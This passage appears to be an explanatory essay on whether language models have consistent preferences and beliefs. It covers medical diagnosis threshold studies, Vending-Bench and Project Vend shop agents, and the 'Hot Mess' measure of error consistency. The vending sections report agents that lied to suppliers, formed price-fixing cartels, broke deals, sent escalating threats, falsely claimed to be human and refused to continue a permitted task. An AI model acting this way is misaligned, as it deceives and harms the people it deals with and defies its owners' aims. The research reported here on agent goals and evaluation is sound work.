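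These choices are better evidence that models have preferences, because each one determined what the model did next. But the models didn't have to do anything extra to get the task they preferred. An experimenter could look for a motive by making that task harder to reach, for example by requiring a model to finish ten dull conversions before writing about what it liked. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models of 2026, so stronger models might work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

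### What people say and what they do

People's stated values also differ from their conduct. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) summarises work in economics and marketing on this gap. When asked, people tend to describe their ideals or give answers that make them look good. Their choices also depend on what they can afford and what they have to give up.

Gu and colleagues looked for a similar gap in models. For instance, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what a self-driving car should do in such a case. The probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the specific ones. Some of this change isn't inconsistency, because the specific cases changed the facts. In one, the car had to kill two people to save five, and accepting one death doesn't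 commit anyone to accepting two. Wang and colleagues object that the specific cases were also hypothetical, so the experiment compared two kinds of statement.

Games test behaviour more directly than questions do. Economists use short questionnaires to measure how much people care about others, and experiments have linked the answers to people's behaviour in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this link doesn't hold directly for language models. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than in the games, a bias also seen in people who want to look good.

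Context changes human choices too, often in the same way. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to buy the premium version of a product when cues framed the purchase as a pleasure rather than as practical. Such cues also push people towards the premium version. Context dependence alone therefore can't show that models lack values unless it shows the same of people.

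Asking a model why it chose something reveals only a little about what influenced the choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each rated on four qualities such as safety and durability. They estimated how much weight a model gave to each quality from its earlier choices, and used the estimate to predict 80% of its later ones. But the quality the model named as most important matched the one with the most influence in the estimate only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimate. Psychologists have long found that people also misreport the causes of their decisions.

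The closest human parallel to Zhou and Ackerman's result is someone who ranks health first and never exercises. We don't usually conclude that this person wants nothing, because they may be tired or want to spend the evening with friends, and they will probably still work harder for a bonus. When people don't act on a stated value, we can usually identify another motive that outweighed it. In the writing tasks, we don't need a rival motive to explain why the preferred outcome had no effect. Telling the models to try harder did improve their work.

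## Language models making medical diagnoses

A ranking of outcomes shows what a language model favours but not what it believes, and most decisions depend on both. Suppose a model tells a patient with heart disease that they are healthy. It may have thought the disease very unlikely, or thought it quite possible but put more weight on avoiding a false alarm than a missed diagnosis.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. They asked models how likely an illness was and, in a separate conversation, what diagnosis the models would make. Using both answers for many patients, the researchers could work out which priorities would make the diagnoses sensible.

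### When to diagnose an illness

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill. A false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. Diagnosing illness then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Declaring the patient healthy has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Diagnosing illness is better when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

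$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. A doctor who treats a patient with a 15% chance of having an illness may therefore be quite sure that the patient doesn't have it.

Doctors can also defer the diagnosis, for example by ordering more tests. If deferring costs $c_D$ whether or not the patient is ill, it is the best choice when it costs less than either diagnosis, which happens when

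$$\frac{c_D}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_D}{c_{FP}}.$$

With losses of 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a missed illness and 0.45 for deferring, the doctor should defer when the probability of illness is between 5% and 55%.

| Probability of illness | Cost of diagnosing illness | Cost of declaring healthy | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.45 | Declare healthy |
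| 8% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.45 | Defer |
| 30% | 0.70 | 2.70 | 0.45 | Defer |
| 70% | 0.30 | 6.30 | 0.45 | Diagnose illness |

At the 10% threshold, either diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.9. A doctor who can't defer and picks the better diagnosis never faces a higher expected loss than this, so deferring is never worthwhile if its loss is more than 0.9.

### Inferring costs from diagnoses

A single diagnosis reveals only a little about a model's priorities. Suppose a model must call each patient ill or healthy, and it diagnoses illness in a patient it considers 20% likely to be ill. Its threshold for diagnosing illness must be at most 20%, so it treats a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it calls another patient healthy at a 15% chance of illness, it treats a missed illness as at most about 5.7 times as bad. More patients would narrow this range further if the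 model always used the same threshold.

Real choices are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model usually, but not always, picks the cheapest action. The probability that it picks action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}},$$

where $L(a)$ is the expected cost of $a$ given the probability that the model reported. A program then finds the three costs that make the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because larger costs and less erratic choices have the same effect in the formula. The costs may depend on the diagnosis and the illness, but not on anything else about the patient. Without that restriction, some set of costs would fit any behaviour at all, as with the twitching robot.

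The researchers used four tasks. Two used real data, one from heart patients' records and the other from a US health survey that covers diabetes. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used probability models built by a pediatric specialist. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In the diagnosis prompt, they asked each model whether it could decide and which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose. They counted "can't decide" as deferring.

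The researchers also asked each model what the three costs should be, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often a model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given the model's probability for that patient and each set of costs. For the last two columns, the researchers included a probability in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
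|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

With an ordinary prompt, the fitted costs explained 61% to 82% of decisions. Picking one of three actions at random would match a third of the time, so the models' choices had some structure. But a high percentage can also mean that a model hardly distinguished between patients. If a model always deferred, a deferral cost near zero would explain every decision, and in some tasks the models deferred almost every time.

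The costs that models stated for diagnostic errors predicted their decisions less well than the costs fitted to those decisions. Every model's stated costs gave a missed illness more weight, relative to a false alarm, than its fitted costs did. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs predicted decisions less well than random guessing would.

The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the program chose them to match the decisions. The models were also asked what the costs *should* be, so a model could have given a sensible recommendation without describing its own behaviour. Llama's stated costs for particular patients matched its decisions almost as often as the fitted ones did. Even so, a hospital that asked one of the other models about its priorities would learn little about how that model diagnoses patients.

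### A probability that changed the priorities

When the prompt included GPT-5's own earlier estimate, GPT-5 with high reasoning followed a single set of costs in every case. Adding the estimate should have been a small change, since the model had produced the number itself. But the models deferred less often, as if the cost of deferring had risen. If their beliefs and priorities were separate, the fitted costs would have stayed the same.

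Yamin and colleagues tested the separation more directly by supplying the true probabilities. For each model and task, they predicted how much this would reduce the loss from the model's errors if its priorities stayed fixed. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of −0.26, so larger predicted reductions tended to go with smaller actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used the losses fitted to the new decisions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because those losses were fitted to the same decisions they were used to predict. But the negative correlation is enough to show that supplying a probability did more than correct a belief.

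Part of this may be due to the prompt, which defined "yes" as meaning that the patient was "likely" to have the illness. A model given a figure of 20% can answer "no" because 20% isn't likely in ordinary English, regardless of how harmful a missed illness would be. Its decisions would then switch at 50%, and the fitting program would classify it as treating the two errors as equally bad. GPT-5's perfect score may come more from using the word "likely" consistently than from having consistent medical priorities.

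### Costs set by the user

A hospital may want to decide for itself how much worse one diagnostic error is than the other. Yamin and colleagues specified this ratio in the prompt, then re-estimated the ratio implied by each model's decisions. They measured progress towards the target on a logarithmic scale. If a model started with a ratio of 2 and the user asked for 8, a new ratio of 4 counted as halfway, and anything from about 6 to 11 counted as on target.

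The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up on target, though it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 25% of cases and often didn't move far enough. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 the most likely to move the wrong way.

Newer models did better in a study of emergency triage. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released by OpenAI in early 2026, identified only 48% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the service, and several larger models on the same cases.

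Given one patient with a clear emergency and one without, all of the larger models and GPT-5-mini with high reasoning assigned the higher probability to the patient with the emergency at least 95% of the time. When GPT-5-mini was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%. The service's failures were therefore probably due in large part to how it weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary visits, although nobody outside the company could check the service's instructions.

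Priorities can't be the whole explanation, though. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also leads to more unnecessary visits, and here the unnecessary visits didn't increase. GPT-5-mini's probabilities would also have allowed the service to catch more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary visits in any consistent way.

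Without instructions, the models' fitted priorities varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. For most models, a single threshold explained 80% to 100% of decisions. This is higher than in the diagnosis study, but the models had only two options here, so a random choice would match half the time.

The researchers then asked for ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed these closely when they could reason first, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to them without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Concern for the patient can't fully explain this. It might explain why the Claude models didn't fully follow a ratio of 1:10, which implies keeping patients at home unless an emergency is at least 91% likely, but they also fell short when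 the user asked for extreme caution.

A model that weighs errors as the user specifies can still make poor decisions if its probabilities are wrong. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they didn't match how often patients needed emergency care. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could have experts review a sample of cases and then choose the threshold that works best for that model. This can compensate for a model that consistently underestimates risk, as long as it ranks patients correctly.

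### Whether a reported probability is a belief

The fitted costs depend on the assumption that a model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it acts on. If it starts diagnosing illness at a reported 10%, the researchers will conclude that it treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the probability it acts on is 20%, so the true ratio is four.

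In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues checked how much noise in the reported probabilities affected the fitted ratios. Random errors of about 10% in the probabilities changed the ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per patient changed them by less than 2%. Neither check would detect a consistent bias like the one in the example.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier paper on the same four tasks and models. They reasoned that a model's reported probability should reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of being ill, and 20 of them are. If 14 of the 40 patients it diagnoses as ill are actually ill, but only 6 of the other 60 are, its diagnoses contain information that its probabilities leave out.

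Every model failed this test on every task, but mostly by small margins. Knowing a model's decision as well as its reported probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. A second test checked whether a model diagnosed illness more often as the probability of illness it reported rose. Only Llama clearly failed this test, on the fever task.

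A model that passed both tests would behave like a roughly rational agent that held the reported belief. Passing wouldn't prove that the model held the belief, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. The tests also don't require the probabilities to agree with one another. If a model gives smokers a 30% risk and non-smokers 10%, and thinks half of all patients smoke, it should give 20% to a patient whose habits it doesn't know. The models' answers to such questions were often inconsistent, and the models that did well on the other tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

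In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treated belief as something no single answer fully reveals. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might need a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. The researchers inferred one number per patient from some answers and used it to predict the rest. They repeated this with a social deduction game and with forecasts of scientific experiments.

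For the strongest models, a single reported probability ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and was over 90% as useful as a number inferred from all the other answers. This is good evidence that asking a strong model for a probability is a reasonable way to measure its belief. Weaker models were less predictable and often applied different thresholds to equivalent questions. For instance, they tended to require a higher probability before acting when the question described the action as a bet.

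A model's belief can change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the chains. A reasoning model that gives a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another may therefore base the diagnosis on a different belief from the one it reported, even if it is consistent within each conversation.

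### Teaching small models the rule

Some hospitals need small models that can run on their own computers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on decisions from 20 datasets in medicine, finance and other fields. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability the model gave in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted the models' reported probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond normal variation, although the evidence hadn't changed.

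The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired the probability it had given earlier with the action that minimized expected loss at that probability. This trained the models to act consistently with their own probabilities, but not to make those probabilities more accurate. When the models also learned to write out the calculation, three of the larger ones misapplied the losses in fewer than 2% of cases that used familiar wording. They performed well on new subjects, but less well when the losses were presented in new ways. On kinds of payoff that the training had left out, three of the six models did worse than they had when told to reason step by step before training.

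A model also needs to detect when it lacks the information to decide. In another test, an irrelevant sentence, such as how long a treatment takes, sometimes replaced one or both costs. When asked for a short answer, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85% to nearly 100%. Training one model to do both jobs made its decisions worse, so the best system usually used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide.

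### Doctors and heart attacks

Doctors often misjudge probabilities too. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 553 primary-care practitioners overestimated the chance of disease before and after a test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same for 414 doctors in Istanbul, in all six scenarios. Doctors who rarely use numerical probabilities may still make good decisions, so these surveys are weak evidence about how they treat patients.

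Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied doctors' real decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack, using 246,265 visits to a leading hospital's emergency department. They couldn't ask the doctors for probabilities, so they trained a program to predict each patient's risk from the hospital's records.

One way to tell wrong priorities from wrong beliefs is to look at the different errors they cause. A doctor who judges risks correctly but values testing too highly, perhaps because the hospital earns money from each test, will set the risk threshold for testing too low. The doctor will then test some patients who don't need it, but won't miss anyone at high risk. If doctors test low-risk patients and leave high-risk ones untested, no single threshold can explain their choices, so they must be misjudging the risks.

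The doctors tested some patients unnecessarily and failed to test others who needed it. About 62% of the tests cost more than \$150,000 for each year of life they were expected to save. Yet doctors tested only 38% of patients in the program's highest-risk group, which covered the top fifth of the range it used to sort tested patients. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided the patients more finely, 15.6% of the untested patients at the very top had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with the 2% risk at which guidelines recommend considering a test.

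The doctors could see things the program couldn't, such as how ill a patient looked, so they weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed with it. The researchers therefore checked what happened to the untested patients. Some may have been too frail for treatment, but many hadn't even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during shifts that tested more people were also less likely to die in the following year.

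Limited attention seems to be part of the explanation. The formula that best predicted whom the doctors tested used 49 variables, while the best formula of the same type for predicting the test results used 224. The doctors weighted the variables they used fairly well, but gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. This fits the account of people as limited machines, though a simple rule that misses this many heart attacks is probably not the best one available to them.

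The triage models seem to have the opposite problem, since they ranked patients well and differed mainly in their thresholds. But they read short written cases that included the important facts, while the doctors had to find those facts in a busy emergency department. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gave doctors and models the same written cases, and most models were about as accurate as the doctors on the unaltered versions. The doctors kept both harmful advice and unnecessary care low, while the models varied much more.

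*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values of 25 physicians from their clinical decisions and found that their priorities differed. Some put more weight on avoiding harm, and others on the patient's own wishes or on fairness. A hospital that wants a model to decide as its doctors do would therefore have to choose which doctors' priorities the model should follow.

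## Agents on long tasks, and whether their errors follow a goal

A diagnosis is a single decision, but a language model that runs a business makes thousands, and many depend on earlier ones. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right but can't recover from a mistake has about a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 steps. On a long task, an agent therefore has to notice and repair its own errors and keep pursuing the same aim.

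### $500 and a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Both work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It searches the web for products and e-mails suppliers, whose replies come from another language model. Goods arrive a few days after it orders them. It then tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Sales depend on the price, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

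Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, did it once, in five hours.

| Agent | Average score | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

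Sonnet had the best average by far, but it made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini made money in four. An owner who cared only about not losing money might have preferred o3-mini. Much of Sonnet's wealth was in unsold stock. In its best run, it kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom.

### How the runs collapsed

Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake about delivery times. A supplier's e-mail gave an expected delivery date, and the agent treated the goods as delivered on the morning of that day. When they came later in the day, its attempt to fill the machine failed. The agent only had to wait or check again, but it usually treated the failure as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

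In Sonnet's shortest run, the model also wrongly thought it would fail after ten days without a sale, and it announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It still had $476, but it refused every time it was reminded to continue, saying the business no longer existed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped using its tools correctly. For about 1,300 messages, it wrote that it would move on to the next day but did not issue the command to do so.

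These agents had different faults. Haiku was still trying to get its money back, which would have made some sense if the supplier had kept the goods. Sonnet also began with a false belief, but it eventually gave up on profit altogether. o3-mini kept its stated aim but failed to carry it out.

A shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, though they could also keep notes. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after this window filled up, and across nine models the day the window filled up was almost unrelated to the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Its sales also didn't rise when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, apparently because it often just waited for the next day.

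### Higher scores and broken deals

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year and scores the agent only on the money it has in the bank, so hoarding stock no longer raises the score. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, some suppliers now try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, with a margin of ±$1,074. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. The margins of these four models were between 7% and 19% of their averages. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, its margin would have been at least 20% on any usual measure of spread, so none of the four seems to have lost everything in any run.

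They still earned far less than they could have. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's average. That estimate is calculated rather than based on a person's actual result.

The more capable agents mostly kept pursuing profit, but sometimes by means an owner would reject. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote. It also planned to supply a competitor to control the competitor's prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reported that, in separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

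Andon Labs also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements.

Opus 5's $11,182 is its average on the leaderboard for a single machine, where it has no competitors to make deals with, so broken deals can't explain the figure, although lies to suppliers might. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) attributes it to both lies and broken deals. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark, makes the general point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

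These agents differ from the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal in training. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, describes instructions that stress maximising profit, and the agents appear to have done roughly that. A real owner would also want them to obey the law and keep their suppliers' trust. The agents may have known this and ignored it, or treated the exercise as a game in which those wishes didn't matter.

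### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had a model run a real shop, which Andon Labs helped set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet named Claudius, chose the stock and prices and talked to customers over the office chat. According to the programmer Simon Willison, its instructions included "Your task is to generate profits".

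Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes and other items at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

In the blazer episode, Claudius seems to have lost track of what it was doing. It may have sold the cubes cheaply for a different reason. Developers train language models to be helpful to the people they talk to, and a shopkeeper who mainly wants to please customers will give too many discounts. If so, Claudius was fairly consistently trying to please customers rather than make a profit.

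The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius got customer-record software and better information about its stock. AllMind AI's *Project Vend* summary also mentions an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, and another agent that made merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the models and the set-up changed together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

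The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate the agents and that the shop ran into legal problems. Claudius was making a profit by then, but it still needed people to stop it from agreeing to things it shouldn't.

### Splitting an error in two

It is hard to tell from one bad run whether an agent has the wrong aim or is just erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same task many times and check whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. They divide the error into two parts:

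$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around their average. Suppose a shop should order 100 cans, and three agents each place the order four times.

| Orders in four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
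| 70, 130, 70, 130 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| 110, 130, 110, 130 | 120 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

The first agent might believe that demand is higher than it is, or want a full storeroom. The second has no consistent tendency to order too much or too little. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

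The same formula works for computer code, which either passes a test or fails it. If an agent passes a test in a share $p$ of its runs, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Variance therefore makes up

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

of the error. An agent that passes in 24 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 80%, and one that passes in 3 of 30 has 10%. For a task with several tests, the figure is the chance that another run would pass a test that this run failed.

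### Longer runs, less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software projects, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

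As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error on every type of task. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

Longer reasoning also tends to occur on harder questions, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. They split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Both halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. The same was true of bug fixes that took more actions than usual.

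Telling a model to think for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself may not cause error-incoherence. A run may become long because the model is already confused. The separate question of how much thinking is worthwhile came up in the mail sorter example.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger models in Meta's Llama 3 family didn't make less consistent errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

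Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

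Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing the bias. If we average four independent orders from the third agent above, the variance falls from 100 to 25, and its share of the error falls from 20% to about 6%. A shop can average several proposed orders before it sends one, but it usually can't run the same week four times and average the results.

### What the ratio leaves out

The critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that variance can account for a high share of an agent's error even when the agent makes very few errors. An agent that passes a test 99.9% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, although most people would call it extremely reliable. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the “Hot Mess” paper, replied that the measure describes the kind of error, not its frequency. He would also prefer such a model to one with consistent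 errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary from one run to the next.

One reader of the critique thought the main finding was trivial because harder tasks bring more mistakes. The comparison within each question answers this objection well. In the coding tests, greater difficulty alone would even lower error-incoherence, because the measure is lower on tests that an agent passes less often.

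The critique is stronger on model size, because in most of the experiments errors became more consistent as models grew, or stayed about as consistent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that errors became less consistent in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those is an opinion survey and the other uses the tiny networks, so both are weak evidence about large language models. He apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post, and in the revised version Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with size as inconsistent.

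The most serious objection is that a wrong answer on a test need not reflect a wrong goal. A small network that always misses the lowest point in the same direction has high bias because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. Hägele and colleagues' method also requires tasks with a clear right answer, which they accept limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals. If a model deliberately behaved well during tests, neither the bias nor the variance would reveal it.

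The cartels also show that an agent's errors can vary across runs yet follow a goal within one. If price fixing counts as failure, Fable 5 failed in 9 of 12 runs, so variance accounts for 25% of its error. Opus 4.8 failed in 4 of 12, so variance accounts for 67%, and most of its error is inconsistent by this measure. Yet within a single run, an agent may plan a cartel carefully and keep it going for months. Customers in that run overpay even if the same model would have competed honestly in eight others.

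In the discussion recorded in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and preferred "cross-sample error-consistency". They also agreed that the study had not examined whether errors within one run fit together. The vending runs suggest that this omission matters a great deal, because Haiku's threats followed from one another, even though it might never have started making them in another run.

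Variation between runs can also be part of a good policy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against an expert is to choose at random, and a business may gain from being unpredictable when it bargains. Treating such variation as error is no problem for exam questions, which have one right answer, but it would be for an agent running a shop.

Even when the variation is a fault, it can have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the ratio combines failures that need different remedies. In Vending-Bench, a reminder to check the storeroom might have helped Haiku, but it would not have helped o3-mini while that model was unable to use its tools.

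### People as a hot mess

The phrase "hot mess" comes from a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, which included a small survey. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked them all by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

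The survey measured raters' impressions, not behaviour. Its question about coherence also combined two different traits, having one simple goal and not undermining oneself. A person with a job, a family and a garden has many goals, but may pursue all of them sensibly. The raters may have rated clever people and large companies as less coherent just because their aims are more complicated.

Inconsistent people can still do harm. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that humans often sabotage themselves and still control the fate of gorillas. A powerful agent with conflicting aims could do a lot of damage before those aims interfered with each other.

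There is little direct evidence on how consistently people perform tasks like these. The person who tried Vending-Bench thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. Backlund and Petersson also expected people's results to vary much less than the models' did, but they had only one human run. To compare people with models properly, researchers would have to give many people the same simulated year, preferably more than once each.

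The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Agents can therefore complete far more long tasks than the models that Hägele and colleagues tested. The index doesn't measure whether Fable 5.2 would fail the remaining 58.7% in the same way if it tried them again. If its failures vary, a second attempt may succeed where the first didn't, but a client would gain little from asking for one if the same failures recur.
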